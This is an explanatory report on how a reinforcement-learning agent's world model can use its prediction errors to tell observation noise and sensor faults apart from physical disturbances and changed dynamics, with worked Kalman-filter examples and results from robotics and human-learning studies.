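# Telling observation noise from changed dynamics in a world model's prediction errors

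## The problem: one prediction error, several possible causes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next observation from the observations so far and the agent's next action. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Feng and Lu, 2026) describes a world model as an internal representation that lets an agent simulate its environment and work out the consequences of an action without performing it. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained one such agent, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to the video game *Minecraft*, without changing its settings. Its world model predicts the outcomes of possible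 actions, a critic network estimates how valuable each outcome is, and an actor network picks the action.

Engineers usually discard the world model once training ends. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, propose keeping it running as a monitor. A trained DreamerV3 agent predicts 16 steps ahead at every moment, and the monitor later averages the absolute difference between these predictions and the real readings. In a test with a simulated walking figure, the predictions closely matched the readings for 500 steps. Domberg and Schildbach then raised gravity by 50%, and the walker dropped to its knees. The error climbed with each later fall.

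The rise in prediction error shows that something is wrong, but a broken tilt sensor could have caused the same rise. Domberg and Schildbach state that a prediction error gives no insight into its source. This matters because the right response to a bad sensor is often wrong for a changed environment.

### The setting in symbols

Two equations describe the situation:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)) + w(t)

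y(t) = s(t) + v(t)

Here t is the time step. The state s(t) is the true condition of the environment, which for a four-legged robot means its joint angles and velocities and the tilt and speed of its body. The action a(t) is the robot's motor commands. The function f is the dynamics, the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. The process noise w(t) covers real effects on the state that f does not include, such as a foot slipping slightly on gravel. The agent never sees s(t), only the observation y(t), which differs from the state by the observation noise v(t).

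The two noise terms behave differently over time. A slip of the foot changes the state, and f carries the effect forward into later states. An error in a reading changes only the number that reaches the agent. (It can still move the robot indirectly, if the agent acts on the false number, but then the action a(t) accounts for the movement.)

*Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau, 2026) uses nearly the same pair of equations, but without the action. The second equation is a simplification because it assumes that every part of the state has its own sensor. A real robot has to infer much of its state from cameras, force sensors and its own past movements.

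The world model contains a learned approximation of the dynamics, f̂, and produces a prediction ŷ(t+1). The residual is the observation minus the prediction:

e(t+1) = y(t+1) − ŷ(t+1)

The residual has one signed entry per sensor channel. If the knee angle reads 0.1 radians above the prediction, its entry is +0.1. Many monitors reduce these entries to one number, the residual energy. This is the squared size of the residual, often scaled by the residual's covariance in normal operation. Squaring discards the sign and direction, as do the absolute differences in Domberg and Schildbach's monitor.

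Penacho Riveiros and colleagues split the residual into four parts: noise in the readings and the motion, the difference between the new and old dynamics, the inaccuracy of the learned model, and the further error from starting the model with a noisy reading. Only the sum of these parts can be observed. They can still test for the dynamics part because they assume that the covariances of the noise terms w and v are known in advance for both the old and new data. This assumption fails for a robot with a deteriorating sensor, because the noise covariance in its new data is unknown.

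### Six causes on one walking robot

A four-legged robot might measure the angle of each joint with an encoder, and its body's acceleration and rotation with an inertial measurement unit (IMU). At least six things can make its residual large.

A sensor glitch is observation noise that corrupts one or a few readings and then disappears. For example, encoders report angles in small discrete ticks, and software often computes velocity by subtracting successive angles, so a jump of one tick can look like a burst of speed. *Contact-Anchored Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged and Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) describes spikes with this cause in the foot velocities of legged robots.

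When sensor noise rises and stays high, v(t) still averages zero but varies more widely. For example, a damaged cable might let in electrical interference that makes the gyroscope readings spread three times as far around the true value as they did in training.

A sensor offset is an error that stays, or slowly grows, in one direction. For example, a gyroscope may report a slow roll while the body is still. Roboticists routinely estimate such offsets. In *Four Simple Proprioceptive Estimators for Legged Robots*, Dellaert, Noh and colleagues (2026) estimate the IMU's biases continuously, alongside the robot's position and velocity. However, according to *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025), the bias estimate from a single IMU drifts when the robot stands still with its ground contacts in one line, and the computed orientation then drifts too.

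A physical disturbance, such as someone shoving a robot, is a real but temporary push on the state, after which the old dynamics hold again. Domberg and Schildbach hit a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a one-metre square. The prediction error peaked at the blow and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had rebalanced.

A dynamics change is a lasting change in f itself. If a leg breaks or its motor weakens, the same commands produce different steps. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) try to detect damage to a single limb from the robot's internal sensors so that the controller can switch to a suitable three-legged gait.

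The last cause is model error, the part of the residual that comes from the world model's inaccuracy under normal conditions. Suppose the robot makes a sharp turn on a steep ramp, a manoeuvre rare in its training data. f̂ matches f poorly there, even though nothing has broken. Such errors can be larger than those from a real fault. In another of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. The smoothed error reached about 1.5 during the ordinary pick-up and fell to about 0.4 while the arm held the ball. Tripling the elbow's gear ratio then raised the error to only about 1.0. Any fixed threshold low enough to detect the fault would also have flagged the pick-up.

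Whether an event was real and whether it lasts are separate questions, but people often simplify them into one, "noise or change?". A shove, for example, is a real event with a temporary effect, while a sensor offset lasts but doesn't reflect a real change in the system.

| | Passing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reading is wrong | Sensor glitch | Rise in sensor noise; sensor offset |
| The state really moves differently | Physical disturbance | Dynamics change |

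Model error has no cell of its own, since it can come and go with the robot's situation.

Existing experiments tend to cover one side of the table. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduces a benchmark with four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of altered physics, but every anomaly persists to the end of the run, so there are no glitches or shoves. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bottom row. Its example is a hand that lifts an unexpectedly heavy cup or is accidentally bumped. The two may look alike at first, but only the weight calls for a lasting correction.

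The categories also overlap somewhat. A gust of wind is a disturbance, but persistent wind is better treated as a dynamics change, as Danesh and Fern do. Their calibration fault multiplies a sensor reading by a constant, so it resembles an offset whose size varies with the measured quantity.

### Direct and filtering predictors

What a bad reading does to the following predictions depends on how the world model uses it. A direct predictor takes the latest reading at face value and predicts from there:

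ŷ(t+1) = f̂(y(t), a(t))

A filtering predictor keeps an internal estimate of the state, ŝ(t), and lets each new reading correct it only partly. In the simplest version,

ŝ(t) = ŷ(t) + K e(t), and then ŷ(t+1) = f̂(ŝ(t), a(t))

where the gain K lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts a knee angle of 0.50 radians, the encoder reports 0.90, and K is 0.25. The filtering predictor moves its estimate to 0.60 and continues from there. A direct predictor continues from 0.90. With K = 1 the two are identical, and with K = 0 the model ignores its sensors altogether. The Kalman filter, the classic method of this type, sets the gain by weighing uncertainty about the state against noise in the sensor, so that noisier sensors get a smaller K. The trace that each cause leaves in later residuals therefore differs between the two kinds of predictor.

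Zhang and colleagues classify TD-MPC2 and PETS, two widely used model-based agents, as models that predict only from the current state. DreamerV3 is a filtering predictor because it updates a hidden state as new observations arrive. At each step, it computes a recurrent memory from the previous memory, the previous latent code (a compressed description of the situation) and the previous action. A dynamics predictor then predicts the new latent code from that memory alone, and an encoder computes the code again from both the memory and the new sensor input. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the previous version of Dreamer, calls the predicted code the prior and the corrected code the posterior.

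DreamerV3 has no explicit K. Training determines how far a new input moves the code, partly through a penalty on codes that the dynamics predictor could not predict. This penalty favours partial correction, but it does not guarantee that the network will discount a false reading.

There is some evidence that recurrent memory helps with noisy input. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a study of a real crane, tested models on forecasting five seconds of motion from clean or noisy starting data. Even from noisy data, its recurrent latent model stayed more accurate than the physics simulator MuJoCo over the whole forecast. This is probably because the recurrent state favours dynamics prediction, as the paper suggests, but the test did not isolate that cause. Danesh and Fern made a more direct comparison between a recurrent predictor and a version that used a window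 of past observations instead of memory. Averaged over all their anomalies, the recurrent version detected more reliably, scoring 89.0 against 78.3 on one simulated task and 86.5 against 79.8 on another, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

### How researchers score a detector

Three measures of a detector's performance are common. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal time steps on which the detector raises an alarm. The detection delay is the time between the real change and the alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking (Danesh and Fern multiply AUROC by 100).

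Figures from different studies are easy to misread. Danesh and Fern count false alarms per time step and found rates of around 10%, which would mean about five false alarms a second on a robot running at 50 steps a second. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues count them per trajectory, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, records a missed fault as an alarm at the final step of the run, so its average delays combine late alarms with missed faults. Mittag and colleagues also show that AUROC can overstate a detector's performance. One method, which tracks how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge, looked good until they compared its scores with those from fault-free runs at the same time steps. Its average AUROC then fell to 0.539, because its scores drifted over an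 episode whether or not there was a fault.

A larger limitation here is that all three measures only assess how well a detector finds abnormalities, and not whether it can identify their cause. Both benchmarks label a noisy sensor and altered dynamics as "abnormal", so a detector that gave the two identical high scores could reach an AUROC of 1 even though those scores wouldn't distinguish them.

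### Checking the record before blaming the model

In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) discuss diagnosis under the heading of feedback, when a system compares its prediction with the outcome and may update itself. They list four possible sources of disagreement: a change in the dynamics, a stale observation, an unmodelled disturbance, and an action that the system did not execute as proposed. They warn that treating every prediction error as a fault in the model would corrupt the diagnosis that guides later updates.

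Stale observations and unexecuted actions can be mistaken for the six causes above. A stale observation counts as observation noise in the equations, although the sensor measured correctly and the value only arrived late. Each late value looks plausible by itself, and the best detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark reached an AUROC of only 0.697 on delayed observations. An unexecuted action looks like a disturbance or a dynamics change. If a safety controller overrides a leg command to prevent a fall but the log stores the original command, f seems to have produced the wrong result when it actually received a different input.

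Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something went wrong. If a sensor packet carries the wrong time, the fault lies in the observations. If the packet is right but the model's memory misinterprets it, the fault lies in the state estimate. If the motors applied a different action from the planned one, the fault lies in execution. The fault lies in the dynamics model only when the same executed action leads to a different next state. Applying this rule requires logging observation times and executed actions as well as states, and checking the times and actions before retraining the model.

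Which action counts as "executed" depends on what is being modeled. A model of the robot's physics should learn from the action the motors applied. A model of the robot together with its safety controller may learn from the proposed action, provided that it also models the override rule. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their rule always yields one answer. They cite the gravity and quadcopter experiments as direct evidence that residuals can reveal changed dynamics and unexpected forces, but they think a residual can be traced to a unique root cause only under certain conditions. They also note that studies of real systems often lack the intermediate records needed to identify that cause.

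## Why noise and changed dynamics need different responses

In words, the update rule of a filtering predictor is

new estimate = old estimate + gain × residual

where the gain is the K introduced earlier. More observation noise calls for a smaller gain, because each reading carries less information. A changed world calls for a larger gain, because the old estimate is out of date. Yet both make the residuals bigger.

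The formula for the Kalman filter's gain shows the conflict. For a single quantity that drifts at random, it is

K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

Here P is the variance of the agent's uncertainty after the last reading, Q is the variance of the real change since then, and R is the variance of the observation noise. The denominator is also the variance of the residual, because old uncertainty, real change and noise all contribute to the residual. Equal increases in Q and R therefore raise the residual variance by the same amount, but only Q also appears in the numerator.

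Suppose P = 1, Q = 1 and R = 2, so the residuals have a variance of 4 and the gain is 0.5. Now suppose their variance doubles to 8. If a deteriorating sensor caused this, R has risen to 6 and the gain should fall to 0.25. If the quantity itself has started to move more, Q has risen to 5 and the gain should rise to 0.75. As P adjusts over the next few readings, the gains settle near 0.33 and 0.77 respectively. The size of the errors alone therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should raise or lower the gain.

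A world model uses this rule at two levels. At every step, it corrects its estimate of the state. Over many steps, training corrects the learned dynamics f̂, and the gain is then how far new data moves the model's parameters. The two gains need not rise and fall together. After a shove, a robot should believe its sensors, because its body really has tilted, but it should leave f̂ alone, because its legs still work as before. The same reasoning gives a response for each cause:

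| Cause | Trust in new readings | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor glitch | Lower for a moment | Keep |
| Rise in sensor noise | Lower from now on | Keep |
| Sensor offset | Subtract the offset | Keep |
| Physical disturbance | Higher for a moment | Keep |
| Dynamics change | Higher until the model has adapted | Retrain |

The gain argument doesn't work for a sensor offset. If a gyroscope always reads 0.1 too high, every reading pulls the estimate in the same direction. In the simple filter above, the estimate eventually reaches the false value whatever the gain, and a small gain only delays this.

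### Two mistakes and their costs

An agent can mistake noise for change or change for noise, and the update rule gives a rough estimate of the error each mistake causes. If the true quantity is constant, an estimate with a fixed gain K fluctuates around it with a variance of R × K / (2 − K). This is 0.14R for a gain of 0.25 and 0.6R for a gain of 0.75, so an agent that wrongly chooses the larger gain gets an estimate with about four times the variance. If the quantity jumps to a new value, a fraction (1 − K)ⁿ of the jump remains uncorrected after n readings. After five readings, that is 24% with a gain of 0.25 and 0.1% with a gain of 0.75.

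Mistaking noise for changed dynamics does more harm when the agent also changes its dynamics model. Suppose a faulty encoder exaggerates the movement of a robot's knee. If the agent treats this as a change in dynamics, it trains f̂ on movements that never happened and wrongly learns that its motor commands have become stronger. This makes an accurate model wrong, and repairing the encoder won't correct it. The agent has to retrain the model. The agent may also have deleted its older experience as obsolete, although all of it was still valid.

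In the opposite case, the knee motor has lost half its strength and the agent attributes its prediction errors to the encoder. It keeps planning steps that the leg can't carry out, and it discounts the readings that would correct its model. The agent still has its old data, so it can recover once it gives the readings full weight again, but the robot may have fallen by then.

### How people handle the two causes

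Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. They call the gain the learning rate, which is the fraction of a prediction error by which someone shifts their next prediction.

In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019), 39 people played a game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball per turn. The players placed a shield where they expected the next ball to land. In change-point blocks, the cannon had a 0.14 probability each turn of swinging to a random new direction, and otherwise kept its aim. In oddball blocks, the aim drifted slightly from turn to turn, and 14% of the balls landed at random places unrelated to the aim. A ball far from the shield therefore usually meant a new aim in the change-point blocks, but was little help in predicting the next shot in the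 oddball blocks.

Players learned more from surprising balls in change-point blocks and less in oddball blocks, so surprise by itself had no consistent effect on their learning rates. Nassar and colleagues also recorded the P300, a brain response that appears roughly 300 to 700 milliseconds after an event. It grew after both kinds of surprise, but a larger P300 predicted more learning in change-point blocks and less in oddball blocks. Residual energy is similar in that it increases with surprise but can't be used alone to determine the right response.

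Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, found the same split in learning among 63 people who predicted colours instead of cannonballs. Participants also had to reproduce each colour after seeing it. Their reproductions were usually biased towards the colour they had predicted, but this bias was smaller after a surprising colour in both kinds of block. So participants gave more weight to a surprising colour in both, and the kind of block affected how much it changed their next prediction.

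That is the right response to a physical disturbance, which calls for accepting the reading without changing the model. The oddballs in these experiments were real events, so they provide less evidence about false readings. Participants also learned the rules of each block in advance. They could use their knowledge of the likely cause, but they did not have to work it out from their errors.

A learner without such instructions has to estimate Q, which psychologists call volatility, and R, which they call stochasticity, from the same outcomes. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) presents a model that does this. The model runs a Kalman filter for each of many candidate pairs of volatility and stochasticity, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the outcomes well. It can separate the two because volatility strengthens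 the correlation between successive outcomes, while stochasticity weakens it. In simulations of all four combinations of low and high volatility and stochasticity, the model estimated both correctly, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity.

They then disabled one half of the model at a time. Without the part that estimates stochasticity, the model attributed extra noise to volatility and raised its learning rate, the opposite of the correct adjustment. Without the part that estimates volatility, it lowered its learning rate when the world became more changeable. A world-model monitor that can attribute large residuals to only one cause could fail in the same way.

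Piray and Daw also used the full model to reconcile two findings from animal learning that seem to conflict. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone predicts a moderate shock. Rats that then heard a few tones without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals that had been rewarded after only some of the signals from the start were slower to stop responding when the rewards ended than animals that had been rewarded every time. Irregular outcomes were followed by faster learning in the first case and slower learning in the second. The model explains the difference by attributing a sudden irregularity to change and a steady one to noise.

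*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) tested the four combinations on 2,532 people. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins that a hidden bird dropped. The bird's movement created volatility, and wind that blew the falling bags off course created stochasticity. Participants knew about both but had to infer how strong each was. On average, they correctly used higher learning rates when the bird moved more and lower ones when the wind was stronger.

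Fang and Piray identified 349 people who learned faster in stronger wind, which amounts to treating noise as change, and 315 who learned more slowly when the bird moved more, which amounts to treating change as noise. Only 526 clearly adjusted in the right direction to both. The remaining participants fitted none of these three groups.

People do not always respond correctly to noise, even on average. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025), participants raised their learning rates when volatility was higher but showed no overall response to noise. When volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster.

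### Responding to noise by rejecting observations

If the sensors are at fault, an agent can ignore them for a while, which amounts to a gain of zero. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) adds this ability to DreamerV3. It measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's prior and posterior, which are its distributions over the latent code before and after correction by the new input. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In the paper's simulations, surprise increased with the strength of the added noise.

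For an agent with several sensors, the method goes through four steps at every moment:

1. Blank out all the sensors except one, compute the surprise, and repeat this for each sensor.
2. Rank the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Starting again with all the sensors, blank out the most surprising one, then the next one as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. Choose the action using the latent code that gave the lowest surprise in steps 1 and 3.

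With seven sensors, this requires computing surprise 14 times, whereas trying every combination would require 128. In tests, the shortcut performed about as well as the full search. Missing input would raise an ordinary world model's surprise, so Zollicoffer and colleagues also blank out random sensors during training.

They tested the method on three tasks in CARLA, a driving simulator, while up to five sensors failed at once. The failures included random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delayed frames. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the score of the agent that selected its sensors declined only mildly. That agent also did better than one that was trained with random masking but could not choose which sensors to mask. Delayed frames hurt every agent to some extent.

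The second set of tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each robot had three overlapping camera views. The sensor-selecting agent was again the most robust to corrupted views. In all these experiments, however, at least one sensor stayed clean, so the agent could always select a good one.

An agent with a single sensor has no other sensor to switch to, so it falls back on its own predictions. It first reconstructs the incoming image without using its memory and measures the reconstruction error. If the error is below a threshold, which Zollicoffer and colleagues set at five standard deviations from the normal average, the agent accepts the image. Otherwise, it produces a cleaned-up version using its memory and checks again. It uses the cleaned-up image if that passes, and otherwise discards the image and continues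 from the state it had predicted. Its predictions may drift from the truth while it ignores the sensor, so it resets its memory when it next accepts an image.

On CARLA's four-lane driving task, this agent scored higher under every type of noise than an unmodified DreamerV3, an image filter, and a world model designed to suppress irrelevant detail. For all the methods, corrupting a larger share of the images lowered scores more than corrupting each image more heavily. The procedure also helped Cosmos, a world model that generates video, raising the average quality score of its output from 0.755 to 0.810 when 75% of the input video was corrupted.

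The CARLA and Safety-Gymnasium tests did not include changes to the dynamics, but the selection rule suggests that an agent could treat such a change as noise. Suppose gravity doubles and a robot begins to fall. Readings from every sensor that registers the fall conflict with the old model's predictions, so surprise is high. The rule picks the combination of sensors that best agrees with the old model, which may be the one that reveals least about the fall.

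The single-sensor version is less vulnerable to this. Its check ignores memory, so it tests whether an image looks normal by itself, not whether it follows from the previous one. If a robot falls faster than expected, each image may still look familiar, and the agent would accept it. But accepting the images only corrects the state estimate, and the method does not retrain the dynamics model.

Zollicoffer and colleagues ran one small experiment of this kind in the survival game Crafter. They reprogrammed some of the game's cows to attack the player, and gave the agent six representations of the game, such as a greyscale image and a map of dangers. They call the attacking cows "semantic noise", but in this report's terms they are a dynamics change. Selecting representations appeared to make the agent's behaviour more stable, and when the change affected many representations, relying on a single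 one tended to work best. However, the method would not teach the agent that cows are now dangerous.

### Some bad readings need no response

Rejecting a reading also discards any information it contained, so it would help to know which bad readings do harm. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) blacked out the screen at 15 of about 1,860 time steps for an agent trained to play the video game Pong, and the agent's score fell from 21 to 15. To find the cause, they re-ran the game with normal transitions in place of the recorded ones, first over large blocks of time and then over smaller and smaller parts of the blocks that affected the score.

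Only two of the 15 blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the loss. The damage from the first did not appear in the score until step 600. The other 13 blackouts also made the image differ sharply from the expected one, but they didn't affect the result.

The size of an error was also a poor guide to its importance in a learned world model. DIAMOND, a world model of Pong, sometimes predicted a better score than the agent achieved. Li and colleagues corrected its predictions one step at a time until it predicted the real outcome. This took an average of 2.7 corrections when they ranked the steps by effect on the score, 6.0 by error in the predicted image, and 7.3 by error in the latent code. But their method analyses a recording after the event, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to trust the reading it has just received.

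### Responding to change by forgetting

When the dynamics have changed, the agent has to retrain its model. But it trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and most of that data comes from the old dynamics.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compared three ways to deal with this. A DreamerV3 agent learned to make a simulated figure walk, and then either gravity doubled or the motors lost half their gain, so the same command produced half the force. The first version kept training on everything in its buffer. The second restarted its dynamics model from scratch but kept its encoder and its policy, the part that chooses actions. The third kept the whole model but cut the buffer from about 150,000 stored transitions to the most recent 10,000, so that new experience soon replaced the old. Yang triggered the second and third responses at the exact moment of the shift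 so that detection errors would not affect the comparison. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode) over three runs.

| Shift | Frames since the shift | Keep training | Restart the model | Forget old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | 0–90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor gain halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
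| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | 0–90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

The agent that kept training on everything never recovered. Restarting the model worked eventually, but for the first 30,000 frames under doubled gravity it was worse than doing nothing, because the new model had to learn from scratch. Forgetting gave the fastest recovery. Its later lead over restarting was small enough to be chance, and Yang treats the two as tied at that stage. The experiment covers only one task, and all the runs started from the same trained agent. In a separate test with doubled gravity, a CUSUM detector triggered the forgetting and the agent recovered just as well.

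Forgetting did harm when the change was milder. With gravity at 1.5 times its normal strength, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its level before the shift. The agent that forgot levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful, and discarding it lowered the return by about a fifth. The right response therefore depends on how much the dynamics have changed, as well as whether they have changed.

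If a faulty sensor triggered the same response, the agent would discard about 140,000 valid transitions and refill its buffer with corrupted ones. Yang argues that forgetting works because an abrupt shift changes how states evolve but not how observations relate to states, so the encoder remains valid. A sensor fault changes how observations relate to states, while the states themselves evolve as before.

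Yang's detector and the surprise-based rejection of Zollicoffer and colleagues both use the KL divergence between DreamerV3's prior and posterior. Yang computes it during training updates, and Zollicoffer and colleagues compute it for each new set of readings. Yang takes a rise in the divergence as evidence that the model is out of date and deletes old data, while Zollicoffer and colleagues take it as evidence of a bad sensor and ignore new data. Each method did well in experiments built around the cause it assumes, but an agent that ran both would still need another way to decide which response to use.

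### Correcting on two timescales

An agent can also put off deciding whether an error comes from noise or changed dynamics. In Zhang and colleagues' ε-WM model, the main prediction networks stay fixed after training, and each new residual updates two small memories that adjust the networks' output. The fast memory responds at once but shrinks by 20% at every step, so it loses half its content in about three steps. The slow memory doesn't fade. It accumulates residuals through a gain similar to the Kalman filter's, and this gain shrinks when the model estimates that the residuals are noisy.

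In simulations of two robot arms and a one-legged hopping robot, the slow memory moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as far in the four steps after a lasting change as in the four steps before it. After a brief push or impact, it moved no farther than usual. The two corrections helped at different ranges. Removing the fast one increased prediction error one step ahead by 5% to 61%, depending on the dataset, and removing the slow one increased error 40 steps ahead by 10% to 38%. Across five simulated datasets, ε-WM's average error was 16% to 34% lower than the best of ten other models.

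With this design, mistaking a passing event for a change does less harm, because the correction fades and the main networks don't change. However, Zhang and colleagues tested it only with physical events. A sensor glitch would probably fade from the fast memory much as an impact does. But the slow memory accumulates persistent residuals whatever their cause, so a sensor offset would probably lead ε-WM to correct its predictions for a change in the dynamics that never happened.

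## How each cause passes through the residual

The order and signs of successive errors might help identify the right response, which the size of an error doesn't determine. A bad reading, a shove and a change in dynamics each enter the residual at a different point, determined by the equations for the state and the reading.

### The residual of a direct predictor

Suppose the dynamics may have changed from f, the rule that held during training, to a new rule f′. The next reading is then

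y(t+1) = f′(s(t), a(t)) + w(t) + v(t+1)

A direct predictor starts from the reading, s(t) + v(t), so it predicts f̂(s(t) + v(t), a(t)). If the sensor error v(t) is small, this is approximately

ŷ(t+1) ≈ f̂(s(t), a(t)) + A v(t)

where A is the model's sensitivity to its input, meaning how far the prediction moves when the input moves by one unit. With A = 0.9, a reading that is 10 too high raises the next prediction by 9. Subtracting the prediction from the reading gives

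e(t+1) = v(t+1) − A v(t) + w(t) + [f′ − f] + [f − f̂]

where f, f′ and f̂ all take the true state and the action as input.

Observation noise accounts for the first two terms. A false reading affects two consecutive residuals, first as the target of one prediction and then, one step later, as the starting point of the next. A reading that is too high raises the first residual and lowers the second.

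The process noise w(t) enters the residual only once. If a shove moves the robot, the next reading records the new position, and the predictor continues from there.

The term f′ − f is the change in dynamics. It enters the residual at every step while the change lasts, but its size depends on the state and the action. If a knee motor has lost half its strength, the term is zero while the motor is idle and large when the controller commands a large torque.

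The last term, f − f̂, is the model error. It has a sign too, so it can hide a fault. Suppose the model underestimates a joint's movement by 0.1 radians, and then the motor weakens and the joint moves 0.1 radians less. The fault cancels the model error and makes the predictions more accurate. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) derives the same effect for residual energy. The expected energy contains a product of the model's bias and the shift, so a shift that opposes the bias can lower the energy.

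With several sensors, A is a matrix, and an error in one channel spreads to others. For example, suppose a lightly damped pendulum has a period of about six seconds and is read every 0.3 seconds. If the angle reads 0.1 radians too high near the bottom of the swing, the next residual is about −0.096 for the angle and +0.029 for the angular velocity. The velocity residual appears because the model computes a stronger pull from gravity when the pendulum is further out.

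### A test for when the noise levels are known

Penacho Riveiros and colleagues turn this sum into a statistical test. Their world model is a Gaussian process (GP), which fits a smooth function to data and estimates how far the fitted value may be from the truth at any point. This estimated error is small near the training data and grows with distance from them.

The GP predicts the change over one step instead of the next reading, so A = 1 + J, where J is the sensitivity of the predicted change. The false reading's term, −A v(t), is therefore split between two of the four parts of the residual. The noise part contains −v(t), because the observed change is the difference between two noisy readings, and the observation part contains −J v(t), because the GP received a noisy input.

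Penacho Riveiros and colleagues treat the noise and the GP's error as random, with a mean of zero. The mean of the residual is then f′ − f, the change in dynamics by itself. In practice, a GP that has finished training has one fixed error at each state, and the error comes back whenever the system returns there. The covariance allows for this. For a single channel, it is

variance of each residual = (1 + A²)R + Q + G

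covariance of neighbouring residuals = −A R + G′

R and Q are the variances of the observation noise and the process noise. G is the variance of the GP's error, and G′ is the covariance between its errors at the two neighbouring states. The term −A R is negative because the same observation error enters one residual with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Other tests use this pattern directly. For residuals two or more steps apart, only the GP's contribution remains.

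The test has four steps:

1. Collect the residuals from every step and channel of a trajectory into one list.
2. Rescale the list with its full covariance, so that under normal dynamics the entries are independent and each has a variance of 1.
3. Add up the squares of the entries.
4. Find the probability that a normal trajectory would produce a larger sum, and raise an alarm if this probability is below a chosen threshold.

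Under normal dynamics, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The threshold in the last step is therefore also the false-alarm rate per trajectory.

The rescaling makes the test depend partly on the signs of the residuals, even though the test ends in a sum of squares. Suppose R = 1 and A = 0.9, with no process noise or model error. Two successive residuals of +1 then add about 2.2 to the sum, while +1 followed by −1 adds only about 0.7. Sensor noise often reverses the sign from one residual to the next, so these reversals count as weaker evidence of a change.

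### When more data hurts

Penacho Riveiros and colleagues tried the test on two simulated systems. For each, they trained 500 GPs on separate random datasets and applied every GP to 800 trajectories.

The first system was a damped pendulum. In the altered version, gravity acted as if the pendulum were 0.3 radians past its measured angle. Each GP was trained on 10 normal trajectories of 14 steps each. With the false-alarm rate set to 20%, the test detected about 60% of the altered trajectories from their first 10 steps, but only about 45% from their first 20.

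The two pendulums behaved noticeably differently only between steps 8 and 11, so later steps added noise to the sum and almost no evidence. A trajectory of 10 steps has nine residuals with two channels each, so a normal sum averages 18, and the threshold for a 20% false-alarm rate is about 22.8. For 20 steps, the average is 38 and the threshold is about 45.1. To raise an alarm, the sum must therefore exceed its normal average by 7.1 instead of 4.8.

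A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the drop. If the altered dynamics add 7.5 to the average sum during the first 10 steps, the detection rate is about 60%, as in the experiment. If they add nothing in the next 10 steps, the rate falls to about 49%. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues suggest giving more weight to residuals from states where a particular fault should show most clearly, but doing so requires some idea of the fault in advance.

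The second system was a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system that sustains its own regular oscillation. The change raised one coefficient from 0.4 to 0.55. A 20-step test detected about 80% of the altered trajectories at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It worked better than a 10-step test because the effect of the change rose well above the noise between steps 15 and 18.

In the pendulum experiment, the GP's error and the noise contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so either more training data or better sensors would have improved detection. In the oscillator experiment, the GPs had learned from 30 trajectories and their errors were already small compared with the noise, so more training data would not have helped.

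Penacho Riveiros and colleagues present the altered pendulum as a change in dynamics, but its equations fit a sensor fault equally well. If the true angle is the measured angle plus 0.3 radians, the pendulum obeys the original dynamics exactly and its sensor reads 0.3 radians too low. Every altered trajectory could have come from a normal pendulum with this sensor offset, and the test would have raised the same alarms. The alarms therefore show that the readings no longer fit the old model, but not that the pendulum has changed.

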